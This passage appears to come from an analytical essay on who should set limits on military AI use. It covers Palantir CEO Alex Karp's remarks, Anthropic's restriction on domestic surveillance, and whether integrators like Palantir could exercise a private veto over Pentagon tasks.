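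Karp has been blunter about what labs owe the military. At a conference in early March, he warned that the government would nationalize Silicon Valley's technology if the industry took away white-collar jobs and also failed the armed forces (Fortune, 2026). The warning is more a political prediction than an argument about who should decide, and Palantir earns a great deal from the military he was urging others to serve. Still, it suggests that he sees a lab's refusal to cooperate as a threat to the whole industry.

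In Fortune's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'*, Karp also plays down the surveillance dispute, saying that the Department of War "is not planning to use these products domestically". If he was right, Anthropic's ban would have had little practical effect on the Pentagon, which fits the Pentagon's complaint that a supplier should not set such rules at all. But plans can change, and Karp's description of them does not bind the Pentagon or cover civilian agencies. The Internet Governance Project notes that the government plans to use AI through Palantir to help immigration officers track people's locations and finances.

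Palantir has to use its own judgment even if it would rather leave policy to the government. Someone has to decide, for example, whether the system prompt should tell the model to warn an analyst when a proposed target is near a school. A Palantir engineer may know better than anyone at the lab or the Pentagon how that instruction will affect the model's answers. But the engineer works for a company that the Pentagon pays, and voters and the lab may never learn what the instruction was. The Pentagon could use that expertise and still take responsibility by approving the instructions and the rules for choosing models, and by requiring a record of every change.

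Palantir could also decline a task that it considered wrong, as Thayer says any company may. His objection to a private veto would then apply with more force to Palantir than it did to Anthropic, because the Pentagon could not replace Palantir by connecting another model. The shared map, the user permissions and the tools for ordering strikes are all part of Palantir's product. Trump's memorandum covers any "commercial entity", which includes integrators and cloud providers as well as labs.
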